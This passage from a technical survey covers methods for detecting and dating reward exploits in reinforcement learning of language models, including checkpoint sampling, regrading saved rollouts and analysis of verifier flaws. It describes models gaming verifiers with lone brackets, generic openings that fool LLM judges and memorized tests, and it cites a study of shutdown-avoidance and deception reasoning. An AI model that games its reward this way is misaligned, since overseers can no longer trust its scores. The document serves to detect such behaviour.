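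Chen, Li and colleagues dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025). In their runs with the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and accuracy often improved when they turned clipping off. They also calculate that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times larger than the correction from clipping. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because under a random reward the larger part is noise that averages out to zero. A push one-seventeenth as large that always went in the same direction would add up to more than the noise after about 300 updates.

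The runs without clipping are better evidence, but their results depend on the seed. Shao and colleagues also found that unclipped runs could improve or get worse by chance, so a few runs that improve are compatible with either view.

Chen and colleagues think that stronger models benefit because random rewards do less damage when most answers are already correct. A Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps without clipping, before its gradients exploded around step 150, which shows that the effect isn't confined to Qwen. The result is weak evidence against memorization because, as Chen and colleagues note, the Llama model's base model and teacher both show signs of contamination on MATH-500. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also favors memorization, arguing that spurious rewards shift Qwen models toward retrieving stored answers.

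*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that neither memorization nor current accuracy fully explains the gains from random rewards. In 16 paired runs on synthetic arithmetic problems, two OLMo-2 checkpoints were trained on exactly the same stored answers and random rewards. One checkpoint came from the end of pretraining and the other from shortly after the start of mid-training, a later stage with more task-focused text. With answers written by the earlier checkpoint, the earlier one gained 0.6 points on average and the later one 4.5. With answers written by the later checkpoint, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7. Both checkpoints were trained on the same number of rewarded wrong answers, so that number can't explain the difference between them.

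Results varied very widely between runs. In the runs with the earlier checkpoint's answers, the later checkpoint started at 13.5% and gained 4.5 points on average, but its best run ended at 80.0%. With only one or two seeds, a researcher could easily conclude that random rewards do nothing for OLMo, or that they improve it greatly. Gupta and Joshi consider the explanation still open because the studies differ in their prompts, models and use of clipping. A random-reward control therefore needs many seeds and a comparison of averages.

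### Branching from a saved step

A full rerun with a repaired verifier shows whether the exploit depends on the flaw in the verifier, but training may diverge from the original run long before the exploit would have appeared. Branching avoids this by starting from a saved step. Suppose a rerun saved its full training state at step 300, when the exploit had reached 20% of answers. The researcher starts two branches from that step, one with the original verifier and one with the repaired one, and gives both the same prompts in the same order. If the exploit keeps spreading in the first branch and fades in the second, the flaw sustained it.

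The timing of the branch affects how quickly the exploit can fade. Under the repaired verifier, an exploiting answer earns 0, but the update penalizes it only if another answer in its group earns 1. If 90% of answers to a prompt exploit the flaw independently, a group of eight has a 57% chance of containing at least one that doesn't. At 99%, the chance is 8%. In both cases, the non-exploiting answer must also be correct to earn 1. An exploit that persists after the repair may therefore just be too common for GRPO to unlearn.

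Branching from several earlier steps, always with the original verifier, can help show when the exploit became likely. If the exploit begins at widely scattered steps in five branches from step 100, but near step 300 in all five branches from step 250, something between steps 100 and 250 probably made it likely, and the rollouts from those steps are worth reading.

A proper branch needs the optimizer state as well as the weights. Adam changes each weight by

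−η × m / √v

where η is the learning rate, m is a running average of recent gradients and v is a running average of their squares. In the middle of a run, gradients from different batches largely cancel in m. If they were pure noise, m / √v would typically be about 0.23 in size at Adam's usual setting. With a blank optimizer, the first gradient makes up both averages, so the ratio is +1 or −1 for nearly every weight. The first update is then more than four times too large.

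A jolt like this could change the exploit rate by itself. Starting the learning rate low and raising it gradually softens the jolt, but it also delays later changes, which makes the step count unreliable. The average of the squared gradients is slow to recover because, at a common setting, it covers roughly the last 1,000 updates. That is 125 steps in a run like INTELLECT-2, which made eight updates per step. If the optimizer state is missing, the branch with the original verifier must start from the same blank optimizer as the branch with the repaired verifier. The difference between them then still reflects the verifier, although neither branch continues the original run.

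The learning-rate schedule, the position in the data and any reference copy of the model have to continue from the same point too. Deng and colleagues' simulator of hacking runs includes the learning-rate schedule and a smoothing term similar to m. INTELLECT-2's training cluster held the optimizer state but broadcast only the weights, so a contributor who saved every broadcast still could not have branched from the run exactly.

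## Sampling from intermediate checkpoints

Generating new answers from a checkpoint requires only its weights, while resuming training also requires the optimizer state. An outsider with a series of intermediate checkpoints can therefore give each one the same problems and see how the answers change. The results describe the original run, whereas a rerun may take a different path. Testing only the starting model is not enough to predict when an exploit takes over. Deng and colleagues found that a model that hacks more often before training can take longer to reach the point where half its rollouts contain hacks.

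### The procedure

1. Choose a set of prompts and use it for every checkpoint. A random sample of the training prompts is a good default, because the exploit must have earned its reward on some of them.
2. Copy the sampling settings from training, including the prompt template, the temperature and the length limit.
3. Sample answers from the starting model and from every saved checkpoint.
4. Score each answer with the training verifier and with an independent one.
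5. For each checkpoint, calculate the share of answers that the training verifier accepts and the independent one rejects.
6. Find the first interval in which this share rises above the starting model's by more than sampling noise. Then draw fresh answers from the checkpoint at the end of the interval to confirm the rise, and read the answers on which the verifiers disagree.

Huang and colleagues did nearly this when they caught their model answering with a lone bracket.

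The fifth item counts disagreements because subtracting one average score from the other can hide an exploit. Suppose the training verifier wrongly accepts 4% of all answers and wrongly rejects another 4% that are correct but use unusual notation. These errors cancel in the average, so both verifiers may still accept 50% of the answers.

The independent verifier also makes mistakes, and these can look like the start of an exploit. Suppose it rejects 2% of correct answers, all of which the training verifier accepts. If the model improves from 20% to 80% correct without any exploit, the share of answers on which the two verifiers disagree rises from 0.4% to 1.6%. With enough samples, that increase is statistically clear, so someone has to read the answers to tell whether an exploit has begun.

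### How many answers to sample

If an exploit appears in a share r of answers, the probability of seeing it at least once in n independent answers is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of seeing an exploit that occurs in 1% of samples, at least 299 samples are needed (ln 0.05 / ln 0.99, rounded up). For an exploit rate r, the number needed is about 3 / r.

| Share of answers with the exploit | Answers needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
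|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Finding an exploit once shows that the checkpoint can produce it, but doesn't establish when it began if the starting model also produces it occasionally. A researcher needs about 770 independent answers each from the starting model and the checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the exploit rate from 1% to 3% at the 5% significance level.

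These figures assume that the answers are independent, so it is better to sample many problems than to sample many answers to a few. If an exploit works on 1% of problems and the model uses it whenever it can, 300 answers have a 26% chance of including the exploit when they are spread over 30 problems, ten to each, and a 95% chance when each answers a different problem.

A researcher who suspects a particular flaw can sample fewer answers. If the flaw affects 2% of the training problems and the model exploits it half the time on those, the exploit appears in 1% of answers overall. If the researcher samples only from the affected problems, five answers give a 97% chance of seeing the exploit at least once.

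Testing many checkpoints also makes false alarms likely. If 20 checkpoints each get an independent test at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Researchers can always sample more answers from a checkpoint, unlike from a published training curve, so a second sample can settle most of these cases.

### How closely checkpoints can date an onset

The chess models from Pre2Post-Chess-RL have checkpoints saved 100 steps apart. At that spacing, taking more samples from each checkpoint makes it clearer which 100-step interval contains the onset of an exploit, but doesn't shorten the interval.

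A 1,000-step run saved every 100 steps has eleven sets of weights to test, including the starting model. Binary search can find the interval in which the exploit began with fewer tests. The researcher first confirms that the exploit is absent at the start and present at the end, then tests step 500. If the exploit is there, it began in the first half, and otherwise in the second. Repeating this on the remaining half takes at most four evaluations, including the one at step 500, plus the two at the ends. Binary search avoids more tests when a run is saved every 5 steps, because eight evaluations after the two at the ends can search all 200 intervals.

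A binary search over checkpoints works only if the exploit rate never falls after it rises. Suppose an exploit appears at step 250, vanishes by step 400 and returns for good at step 750. The checkpoint at step 500 shows no exploit, so the search continues in the second half and places the onset between steps 700 and 800. If the exploit never returned, the final model would show no exploit and the search would never begin.

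Sampling error can also mislead the search. With 299 answers per checkpoint and an exploit rate of 1%, each test has a 5% chance of missing an exploit that is present. Over four such tests, the chance of at least one miss is about 19%, and a miss sends the search to later steps than it should. With only ten intervals, testing every checkpoint is safer. (The detection agent that Wang and colleagues built for runs with known exploits also searches from coarse to fine, but it compares several checkpoints as it goes, since a single answer may look fine by itself.)

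### How SimpleRL-Zoo labeled its checkpoints

Zeng and colleagues used a version of this method on their own checkpoints, though they were looking for reasoning behavior and not for exploits. They evaluated the models every five steps and had GPT-4o label the answers to OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. GPT-4o looked for four behaviors, adapted from a framework by Gandhi and colleagues:

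- Verification means checking intermediate results.
- Backtracking means noticing an error and explicitly changing the approach.
- Subgoal setting means breaking the problem into smaller steps.
- Enumeration means working through all the possible cases.

The results varied a lot between models. In Mistral-Small-24B, verification and backtracking rose from almost 0% of answers to about 50%. Qwen-2.5-7B and Qwen-2.5-32B already showed these behaviors often before training, and the frequency barely changed, although their answers got longer and their scores improved. Someone who had only the final versions of these two models might wrongly credit training with the behaviors. The two smallest Qwen models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, mainly learned to set subgoals, which they did four to five times as often after training. Mistral-7B, the model that had drifted into gibberish, showed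 little of any of the four behaviors throughout.

Other researchers had tracked reflection by counting words. Zeng and colleagues compared this method with GPT-4o labeling on DeepSeek-Math-7B, using a word list that included "wait", "recheck", "alternatively" and "however". The share of answers containing these words stayed low and almost flat during training, while the behaviors labeled by GPT-4o became much more common. The team read the labeled answers to see why. In one, the model checked its work by recalculating a dot product and the lengths of two vectors before working out the angle between them, but it used none of the listed words. They concluded that keywords correlate only weakly with reflection and verification.

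GPT-4o's labels also have weaknesses. GPT-4o was instructed to "actively identify and emphasize beneficial behaviors" and to look for others not on the list, which probably made it generous. It was not instructed to judge whether a check was sound, so a model that wrote "Let's verify this" and then repeated its answer might well get credit for verification. Zeng and colleagues' reading of the answers helps explain why the keyword counts were low, but it wasn't a blind comparison of early and late checkpoints.

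Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, made such a comparison on another model, Olmo 3 RL-Zero. A panel of human annotators labeled 60 sentences from the base model and the final model without knowing which model had written each one. After weighting, the share of sentences that revised an earlier step was:

| Labeled by | Base model | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| Human panel | 1.3% | 15.9% |
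| Main LLM judge | 26.0% | 12.9% |
| Second LLM judge | 1.5% | 12.9% |

The main judge got the direction of the change wrong because it labeled far too many of the base model's sentences as revisions. Yet its agreement with the panel on individual sentences was moderate to good (a kappa of 0.64, against 0.71 for the second judge). Sixty sentences is a small sample, and the judges labeled sentences, whereas GPT-4o labeled whole answers for Zeng and colleagues. Still, the result shows that overall agreement with humans isn't enough to validate a grader used to date an exploit. The grader also needs separate accuracy checks on early and late checkpoints, because its errors may change as the model's style changes.

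Kou and colleagues also counted the word "wait" in the output of SimpleRL-Zoo's Mistral-Small-24B model and found almost none before or after training. This is consistent with models reflecting without using the usual words, and Zeng and colleagues quote the trained model's output as "let's try another possibility" after its first solution fails. But a judge that applies the label too readily would also produce a rise in labels without a rise in keywords. Determining how much of the increase to 50% was real would require human labels from several steps of that run.

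Counting works better for exploits with a known form. A program can find every answer that consists of a lone bracket, and its accuracy doesn't depend on the checkpoint. Finding exploits that nobody has thought to count requires an independent grader.

### What outsiders have done with released checkpoints

Ai2's model cards left it unclear whether outsiders could get the intermediate RL-Zero checkpoints, but several 2026 studies have since used them or similar checkpoint series from other Olmo models.

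Kou and colleagues came closest to the procedure above when they tracked the word "wait" through the mathematics run of RL-Zero. At each checkpoint, they sampled two to eight answers to each MATH-500 problem, for a total of at least 1,000 answers. The word's frequency rose from 4.9 per 1,000 tokens in the base model to a peak of 17.0 at step 1,900, and ended at 12.4. The share of cases written as "Wait," with a capital letter and a comma fell from 88.9% to 37.5%, mostly between steps 1,000 and 1,900.

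A word that becomes two or three times as common might be padding. To find out, Kou and colleagues wrote two versions of the beginning of a solution, one correct and one with an arithmetic error, and let each checkpoint continue from there. They then recorded how often "wait" appeared within the next two sentences:

| | After an error | After correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47.1% | 19.9% |
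| Final model | 73.7% | 25.4% |

The final model used "wait" more often after both correct and incorrect steps, but the gap between the two rates widened. A stock phrase would follow both about equally often, so the word was still related to errors. To test for format gaming with the same design, a researcher could plant an error in the reasoning section at each checkpoint and see whether the final answer changes. If the answer stops changing after some checkpoint, the model has probably stopped using its written reasoning.

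Kou and colleagues also trained the same base model for 400 steps with their own GRPO recipe. The rate of the word "wait" fell to 0.81 times the base model's, whereas in Ai2's run it had risen to 1.58 times by the same step. Someone who reconstructed Ai2's run with a roughly similar recipe would have got the direction of this change wrong, which is a good reason to use the original checkpoints when they exist.

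*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested 13 intermediate checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B-Think, each on 76 scenarios in which a model might try to avoid shutdown, copy itself or deceive its overseers. GPT-4o judged whether each response expressed reasoning of that kind. The share that did was 25.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 46.1% at step 200 of reinforcement learning and 11.8% at the end.

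The results show the fall convincingly, but not the rise during reinforcement learning. The rate had already reached 38.2% after preference tuning, which came between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. From there to the peak at step 200, it rose by six scenarios (from 29 to 35), or about one standard error. A second judge agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of the responses at step 200, little better than a coin toss. Alparslan and colleagues also limited responses to 1,024 tokens. Ettinger and colleagues report that the model's answers grew longer during reinforcement learning, so the limit may have cut off more of the later responses before they reached anything the judge could flag.

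Using the fine-tuned model as the baseline would therefore move a change that happened during preference tuning into the reinforcement learning run.

*Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy and answer length at 19 checkpoints of the RL-Zero code model, up to step 1,950. It also merged the checkpoints from steps 1,500 and 1,950. The merged model solved 83.7% of the problems in the coding benchmark HumanEval+, compared with 82.8% and 82.0% for the two original checkpoints.

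*You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) reports that the weight changes in RLVR lie mostly along a single direction and grow almost linearly with the step, which suggests a possible way to search between saved checkpoints. If the finding holds, averaging the weights from steps 300 and 400 should roughly reproduce the missing step 350. A researcher could first test this by averaging steps 300 and 500 and comparing the result with the real step 400. The paper's single-direction approximation preserved most of the models' performance on mathematics problems, but a rare exploit might depend on the small part of the change that it leaves out.

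*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) compares checkpoints from a training run using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features. The features that reinforcement learning strengthened were tied to the prompt. The "exploitation" in the title refers to shallow patterns in the text, not to fooling a verifier. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) trains probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal state, on one Olmo-3-Instruct checkpoint and applies them to later ones. Probes trained at step 100 scored about as well at step 400 (0.742) as at step 100 (0.740). A probe that detects an exploit might also work across checkpoints, though nobody seems to have tried it.

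*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) describes an easier test that requires no access to the model's internals. One model writes the opening of an answer and another continues it. The base version of Olmo-3-7B matched the trained version's accuracy when the trained version wrote the opening, up to just after the first blank line. Swapping openings between an early and a late checkpoint could show whether an exploit depends on how the answer begins.

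None of these studies set out to look for reward exploits, and no other outside search of released reinforcement learning checkpoints for exploits is known. The materials for such a search are available. The model card for Ai2's *Olmo 3.1 7B RL Zero Code* identifies the training problems and links to the training code. Yang and colleagues used a grading tool that runs each program against the benchmark's original tests and a set of additional ones. An easy first step would be to plot, for all 19 checkpoints, the share of programs that pass the original tests but fail the additional ones. A rise in that share would be a reason to read the programs, but it wouldn't be enough to establish reward exploits because many of the programs would just contain ordinary bugs.

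### What sampling can miss

The test problems may not include any on which the exploit worked. One checker described earlier accepts answers that are off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or larger. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so sampling on AIME would not reveal that a model had learned to exploit this flaw. Zeng and colleagues trained on GSM8K and MATH but labeled answers to OlympiadBench. This is sensible for studying reasoning in general but could miss an exploit specific to the training problems.

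The prompt can matter as much as the problem. In the RL-Zero mathematics run, the rate of "wait" rose from 4.6 to 17.1 per 1,000 tokens on GSM8K. It rose only from 0.03 to 0.22 on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning that Kou and colleagues gave with worked examples in the prompt. Someone who used only MMLU-Pro would have concluded that the model hardly ever wrote the word.

Sampling settings can change the measured size of an effect several-fold. At a temperature of 1.0, the final RL-Zero model wrote "wait" about 2.5 times as often as the base model. At 0.6, the ratio was 15 (76.5 against 5.1 per 1,000 tokens), and 29.1% of the RL-Zero model's answers hit the length limit. Both measurements are valid, but measuring how often the model produced a behavior during training requires sampling with the training settings.

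Even careful teams don't always keep the settings constant. In their main results, Zeng and colleagues sampled trained models at a temperature of 1.0 but mostly used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, for the base models. Greedy decoding gives only one answer per problem, so it might never show an exploit that a base model would use in 5% of its sampled answers to every problem. The exploit would then appear to begin during training. They also allowed 16,000 tokens in evaluation but only 8,192 in training, so an answer that would be cut off in training might finish in evaluation and earn a reward it couldn't get before.

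A short-lived exploit can also begin and end between two checkpoints. If an exploit lasts 60 steps and checkpoints are saved every 100 steps, there is a 40% chance that none is saved during the exploit, assuming it is equally likely to begin at any point in the interval. An exploit might end that quickly if it worked on only a few problems that came up close together, or if the team noticed the flaw and repaired the verifier. The updates from those 60 steps would still have shaped the later model, but only the rollouts from those steps would show what it had been rewarded for.

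## Regrading saved rollouts

Training rollouts are the most direct evidence of verifier exploitation because they include the answers that were rewarded. Answers sampled later from a checkpoint may not include a trick that appeared once in 500 training answers. If the rollouts were saved, an outsider can regrade them, which means scoring the original answers again with a stricter or independent verifier, and then read the answers that the two verifiers scored differently.

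Readers can also use saved rollouts to distinguish the first rewarded exploit from the onset of exploitation. The first rewarded exploit is a single answer, which may be an accident. Onset comes later, once the exploit has become more common than it was in the starting model. Since the rollouts include the other answers to the same prompt, readers can work out how strongly the update reinforced the first rewarded exploit.

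A useful record needs these fields for every answer:

| Field | Use |
|---|---|
| Step | Places the answer in the run |
| Policy version | Identifies the weights that wrote the answer, which may be older than the step number suggests |
| Prompt, with its reference answer | Allows regrading, and groups the answers so that a reader can recompute their advantages |
| Full text | Shows how the model reached its result |
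| Extracted answer | Separates mistakes in finding the answer from mistakes in judging it |
| Reward | Gives the score that the update used, ideally with each component listed separately |
| Verifier version | Fixes the code or, for a model-based verifier, the weights and the grading prompt |
| Whether truncated | Distinguishes an unfinished answer from a wrong one |

The record should include the groups that a filter like DAPO's threw out, because these may contain the prompts on which every rollout uses an exploit.

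### A worked example

Suppose a run saves 512 rollouts per step. Between steps 100 and 300 the training reward rises from 0.50 to 0.60. A stricter verifier scores the same answers and finds no improvement:

| | Step 100 | Step 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Both verifiers accept | 246 | 241 |
| Only the training verifier accepts | 10 | 66 |
| Only the strict verifier accepts | 10 | 15 |
| Both reject | 246 | 190 |
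| Training reward | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Strict score | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The 66 answers in the second row are the ones to read. If, for example, 9 of them are correct answers that the strict verifier failed to recognize and the other 57 put several candidate numbers in the answer box, then the exploit is listing several candidates, and it accounts for 11% of all answers at step 300.

An exploit is easier to date once it is known, because a short program can count the boxed answers that contain more than one number at every step, leaving out problems that have several correct answers. If answers cluster by prompt as strongly as in the earlier example, the rate at a single step must reach about 6% to be distinguishable from a starting rate of 1%. Pooling ten consecutive steps and comparing them with an equally large sample from the starting model lowers that threshold to about 2%, but dates the exploit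 only to within ten steps.

Scoring the same answers with both verifiers also reduces noise. If the answers are independent, the 10-point gap at step 300 has a standard error of about 1.7 points. It would be about 3.1 points if each verifier had scored a separate sample of 512 answers.

A reward that rises while the strict score stays flat can also mean that the model has only learned the notation the training verifier accepts. In that case the third row of the table would shrink, whereas an exploit makes the second row grow.

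### What rule-based verifiers get wrong

Before training the Skywork models, He et al. regraded saved answers to choose a verifier. They ruled out two of five rule-based math verifiers after checking a small sample by hand. The Qwen2.5 verifier lost parts of expressions when reading them, such as the exponent in a², and the PRIME verifier sometimes stalled.

They ran the others on answers that the 7B starting model had written while the team was estimating how difficult each problem was. For each verifier, they counted how many answers to each problem it accepted, and they combined these counts with human judgments. The verifiers from verl and DeepScaleR wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers more often than Math-Verify, a checker from Hugging Face. (The counts alone would not have settled this, since two verifiers can each accept four of eight answers without accepting the same four.)

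The final reward function extracts the answer that follows the reasoning and accepts it if its parsed text matches the reference exactly. Otherwise, Math-Verify decides whether the two expressions are equal. He et al. call it crucial to put the reference answer inside a LaTeX box before parsing it, because the expression can change without the box. Regrading old rollouts with Math-Verify but without the box could therefore give the same answers different rewards.

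Huang and colleagues also tested verl's checker, which mostly compares strings, and found that practically everything it accepted was correct. This seems to conflict with the Skywork team's finding of more false positives, but the Skywork team gives no rates, so the difference may be small. More importantly, neither team tested answers from a model trained against the verifier. Even if 99% of the answers a checker accepts from an ordinary model are correct, the checker can still have a flaw that such a model never triggers.

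False rejections are much more common, especially outside mathematics. On WebInstruct-Verified, a set of questions from fields such as physics and finance, Huang and colleagues found that verl's checker accepted only 35% of the correct answers and Math-Verify accepted 47%. Regrading science rollouts with a rule-based verifier would therefore produce many disagreements unrelated to exploits.

Programs are harder to regrade than numbers, because the result depends on the software that runs them. The Skywork team's sandbox, the isolated environment for running the model's code, caused several kinds of error:

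- It stopped any test that used more than 50 GB of memory and counted the program as wrong.
- An early version ran tests in parallel in a way that could crash the sandbox and return incorrect results. The team rewrote that part.
- It couldn't handle problems for which one input has several valid outputs, so it could reject a correct program.

A reward of 0 can therefore result from a wrong program, a memory limit or a crash, and the record should include the cause. A repair like the second one, made partway through a run, would raise the reward curve even if the model had not changed.

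### When a model does the grading

In the run where a lone bracket earned the reward, the verifier applied rules first, and the fine-tuned model then reviewed only the answers the rules had rejected. If the record shows which stage accepted each answer, a reader can start by regrading those the model accepted, since the rules seldom accept a wrong answer.

On a fixed set of answers to DeepScaleR problems, 98% of the answers accepted by this two-stage verifier were correct. It nevertheless failed on all three datasets that Huang and colleagues used for training:

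| Training problems | Step where the training reward left GPT-4o's score | Best test result, rules alone | Best test result, with the fine-tuned verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | about 450 | 55.0 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 400 | 58.7 | 55.5 |
| WebInstruct-Verified | about 200 | 41.4 | 35.9 |

The first two rows are averages over six mathematics benchmarks. The third is accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions on which the starting model scored 36.4. On the science questions, the gap between the two scores grew to about 0.2, and the model scored slightly worse after training than before.

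These are the steps at which two plotted curves visibly diverge, so the exploits probably began earlier. Huang and colleagues graded 1,000 fresh samples at each checkpoint. Each training step produced 8,192 rollouts (1,024 prompts with 8 answers each), so regrading the saved rollouts would have given them about eight times as many answers, at every step instead of only at checkpoints.

A further test measured how often 13 kinds of fake answer fooled each verifier on 471 problems. The fine-tuned verifier accepted empty symbols, such as a bracket, in 29.5% of cases and gibberish in 10.6%. Before fine-tuning, the same model accepted empty symbols in 23.6% of cases and gibberish in 20.8%, yet the run that used the model in this form showed no exploit.

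Huang and colleagues suspect that the model in training was too weak to find the flaw. The model may also have missed it by chance, since training can only reinforce a bracket once the model has produced one. A list of a verifier's weaknesses helps a reader know what to look for in the rollouts, but it can't establish when an exploit began or whether one occurred.

Discriminative verifiers, which output only a verdict, were harder to exploit. One with 3 billion parameters accepted empty symbols in 0.2% of cases. When Huang and colleagues trained with it, the training reward and GPT-4o's score never differed by more than 0.004. Such a verifier would also be a good choice for regrading, provided the run had not used it.

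A much larger judge can also fail. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) describes a run in which Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct decided whether answers matched the reference. The model in training ended up writing only short, generic openings and no solution, and the judge kept accepting them. Answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while the model drifted sharply from its starting point.

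A length curve shows a collapse like this clearly only once it is well advanced. Suppose normal answers average 500 tokens and 2% of answers have become 20-token openings. The average falls only to about 490, which a reader would take for noise. In the saved rollouts, about ten of 512 answers would be conspicuously short, all with a reward of 1.

The choice of a second judge also needs care. Zhao and colleagues had several models grade one such generic opening as the answer to general-knowledge questions. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted it 67% of the time and GPT-4o 29%. If a run had collapsed entirely to that phrase, regrading with GPT-4o would show a large gap but still give a score of 29% to a model that solved nothing.

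Huang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B accepted empty symbols in 0.4% of cases, while Zhao and colleagues report 35% to 50% for single punctuation marks. Differences in the grading prompt may explain much of this gap. Zhao and colleagues found that judges were considerably harder to fool when the prompt left out the question. Huang and colleagues normally left it out for models they had not fine-tuned, and told those models to reject nonsense. The two studies also used different questions. Reproducing the rewards therefore requires a record of the judge's prompt as well as its name.

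### No partial credit for code

A program can pass some of its unit tests without solving the problem, for example by checking for the inputs shown in the problem statement and printing the matching outputs. Jaghouar and colleagues ruled out partial credit for INTELLECT-2's code to discourage this kind of reward hacking.

With partial credit, GRPO can reinforce memorizing a few tests as strongly as solving the problem. Suppose 15 of 16 programs pass no tests, and the last passes 3 of 10 because it has memorized them. If each test is worth 0.1 points, that program earns 0.3 and the others earn 0. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the 0.3, so the memorizing program gets an advantage of +3.87, the same as if it had been the only one to solve the problem. With a binary reward, all 16 programs earn 0 and the group has no effect.

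Rewarding a program only when it passes every test removes the easy first stage, in which memorizing some of the tests earns partial reward. It doesn't stop a program that passes them all without solving the problem, for instance because the model has seen all the tests before. It also gives no reward to a genuine attempt that passes nine tests but misses a corner case.

A binary reward also discards information that would help date the start of an exploit. If the record includes the result of each test, a reader can count the programs that pass the tests shown in the problem and fail all the others. That count could reveal that a model was memorizing the shown tests even while doing so earned no reward.

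### Which weights wrote an answer

Because INTELLECT-2 broadcast new weights slowly, contributors generated answers with weights that were at least two steps old. Each step included eight optimizer updates, so those weights were at least 16 updates behind the model being trained on the answers.

The delay rules out some explanations for a change in the rollouts. If a new exploit earns its first reward at step 200, that reward can't affect the rollouts before step 202, so a rise in the rollouts for step 201 must have another cause.

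The gap may differ between answers in the same batch. Jaghouar and colleagues report that contributors with fast connections received new weights earlier and began generating answers sooner. A contributor whose download was corrupted skipped that version and waited for the next one. The step number therefore identifies the update that used an answer, but not exactly which weights generated it. The system already computed a checksum for every version of the weights, and saving it with each answer would have identified the version used.

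Without a version label, a reader who has the checkpoints could try to identify the one that wrote the saved text by computing the text's probability under each checkpoint and comparing it with the logged probability. This works only if the logged probability was computed with the weights that wrote the text. INTELLECT-2's training cluster recomputed the probabilities with its own, newer weights, so a reader using its logs would pick the wrong version. Rounding differences might also make neighboring checkpoints hard to tell apart, though averaging over thousands of answers should help.

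### Right answers reached by guess and check

Comparing final answers can't detect an exploit that produces the correct answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) studies solutions that replace the step a problem was meant to test with guessing, searching or recalling a plausible result. One problem asked for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, tested the odd numbers near it and multiplied candidates until one product matched. This search found the right answer without using the number theory the problem was meant to test.

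Whether this counts as cheating depends on the problem. Testing candidates is fine if it is an accepted method and rules out the alternatives. Ren and colleagues object when a model finds one candidate that fits and never checks whether others also fit.

A panel of language models judged 3,528 solutions by eleven models to difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and flagged 33.2% of them. Among solutions with a correct final answer, it flagged the smallest share for Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview (8.2%) and the largest for GPT-4.1 (44.1%). On a separate set of easy textbook problems, it flagged only 2.2%.

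The panel is a blunt instrument for dating a change. Compared with experts' labels on a sample of difficult problems, it missed 39% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound solutions. If the true share of shortcuts is h, the panel reports about

0.17 × (1 − h) + 0.61 × h = 0.17 + 0.44 × h

so a real rise of 10 points appears as a rise of 4.4. In one solution, the model claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime. An automated judge believed it, but an expert did the arithmetic and found that the number is 23² × 1,867.

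Checking each step for errors doesn't work well either. A step-by-step checker flagged 85% of the correct answers that used shortcuts, but also 53% of those with a sound derivation. Sound derivations often contain small slips, and a shortcut such as a numerical search can be carried out without any errors.

This study tested finished models, so it can't show when the behavior began. Ren and colleagues conjecture that RLVR encourages it, because rewarding the final answer makes guessing and checking a better strategy than giving up, but they claim no causal evidence. Their comparison of successive model versions doesn't clearly support the conjecture. The rate fell from 49.5% to 37.0% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, and from 50.3% to 20.4% between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, before rising to 35.2% in Opus 4.8. But companies change much more than the amount of reinforcement learning between versions.

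Saved rollouts would allow a better test. A researcher could take the correct answers from each part of a run, have experts label how the model reached them, and see whether the share of shortcuts rises over the run. The comparison would have to use problems of similar difficulty. At the start of each new training stage, for instance, He et al. removed the problems that the model had fully solved. The remaining problems were harder, so shortcuts might have become more common even if the model treated each problem as before.

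Faulty training problems could be a good place to look for reward exploits. He and colleagues found items such as "Which number is greater than 0.7", with the answer choices missing. These had survived a filter that removed problems the model never answered correctly in 16 attempts, so the model had matched the reference answer at least once. They suspect that the model had seen similar problems or that the answers were easy to guess. They later used two language models to help remove 1,000 to 2,000 poor problems, but kept any that received at least 9 "valid" votes out of 32. If the model's success rate on the remaining faulty problems rose during training, that would suggest it was getting better at guessing or recalling answers.

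### Public sets of training rollouts

The well-known reproductions list no training rollouts, but some smaller projects have published theirs. Three public datasets record individual answers from reinforcement learning with step numbers, though one of them leaves out the text:

| Dataset | Answer text | Reward | Other fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyTrace | no | no | prompt length, answer length, type of task |
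| *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* | yes | yes | average log-likelihood under the weights that wrote the answer, pass rate for the prompt |
| *PRM-agent-rl-artifacts* | yes | yes | prompt |

*RL in the Wild* (2025) introduces PolyTrace to help engineers design faster training systems. PolyTrace covers seven training workloads, three of them from large-scale model development. It omits the prompts because some of the data is internal, so nobody can regrade its rollouts. However, it lists the length of every answer, so a reader could spot a small but growing cluster of very short answers, like those in the run by Zhao and colleagues, that an average would hide.

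*Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) reuses the answers from GRPO runs to train other models. The release includes the saved rollouts of two models and those from the first 120 steps of a third, which was learning to write code. Outsiders can inspect the verifier because the training code is also included. Matching answers to checkpoints requires the log-likelihood, which is recorded. A reader could run the coding model's saved programs against additional tests, as with the RL-Zero code checkpoints. But 120 steps may be too few to show exploits, because those Huang and colleagues found became visible between steps 200 and 450.

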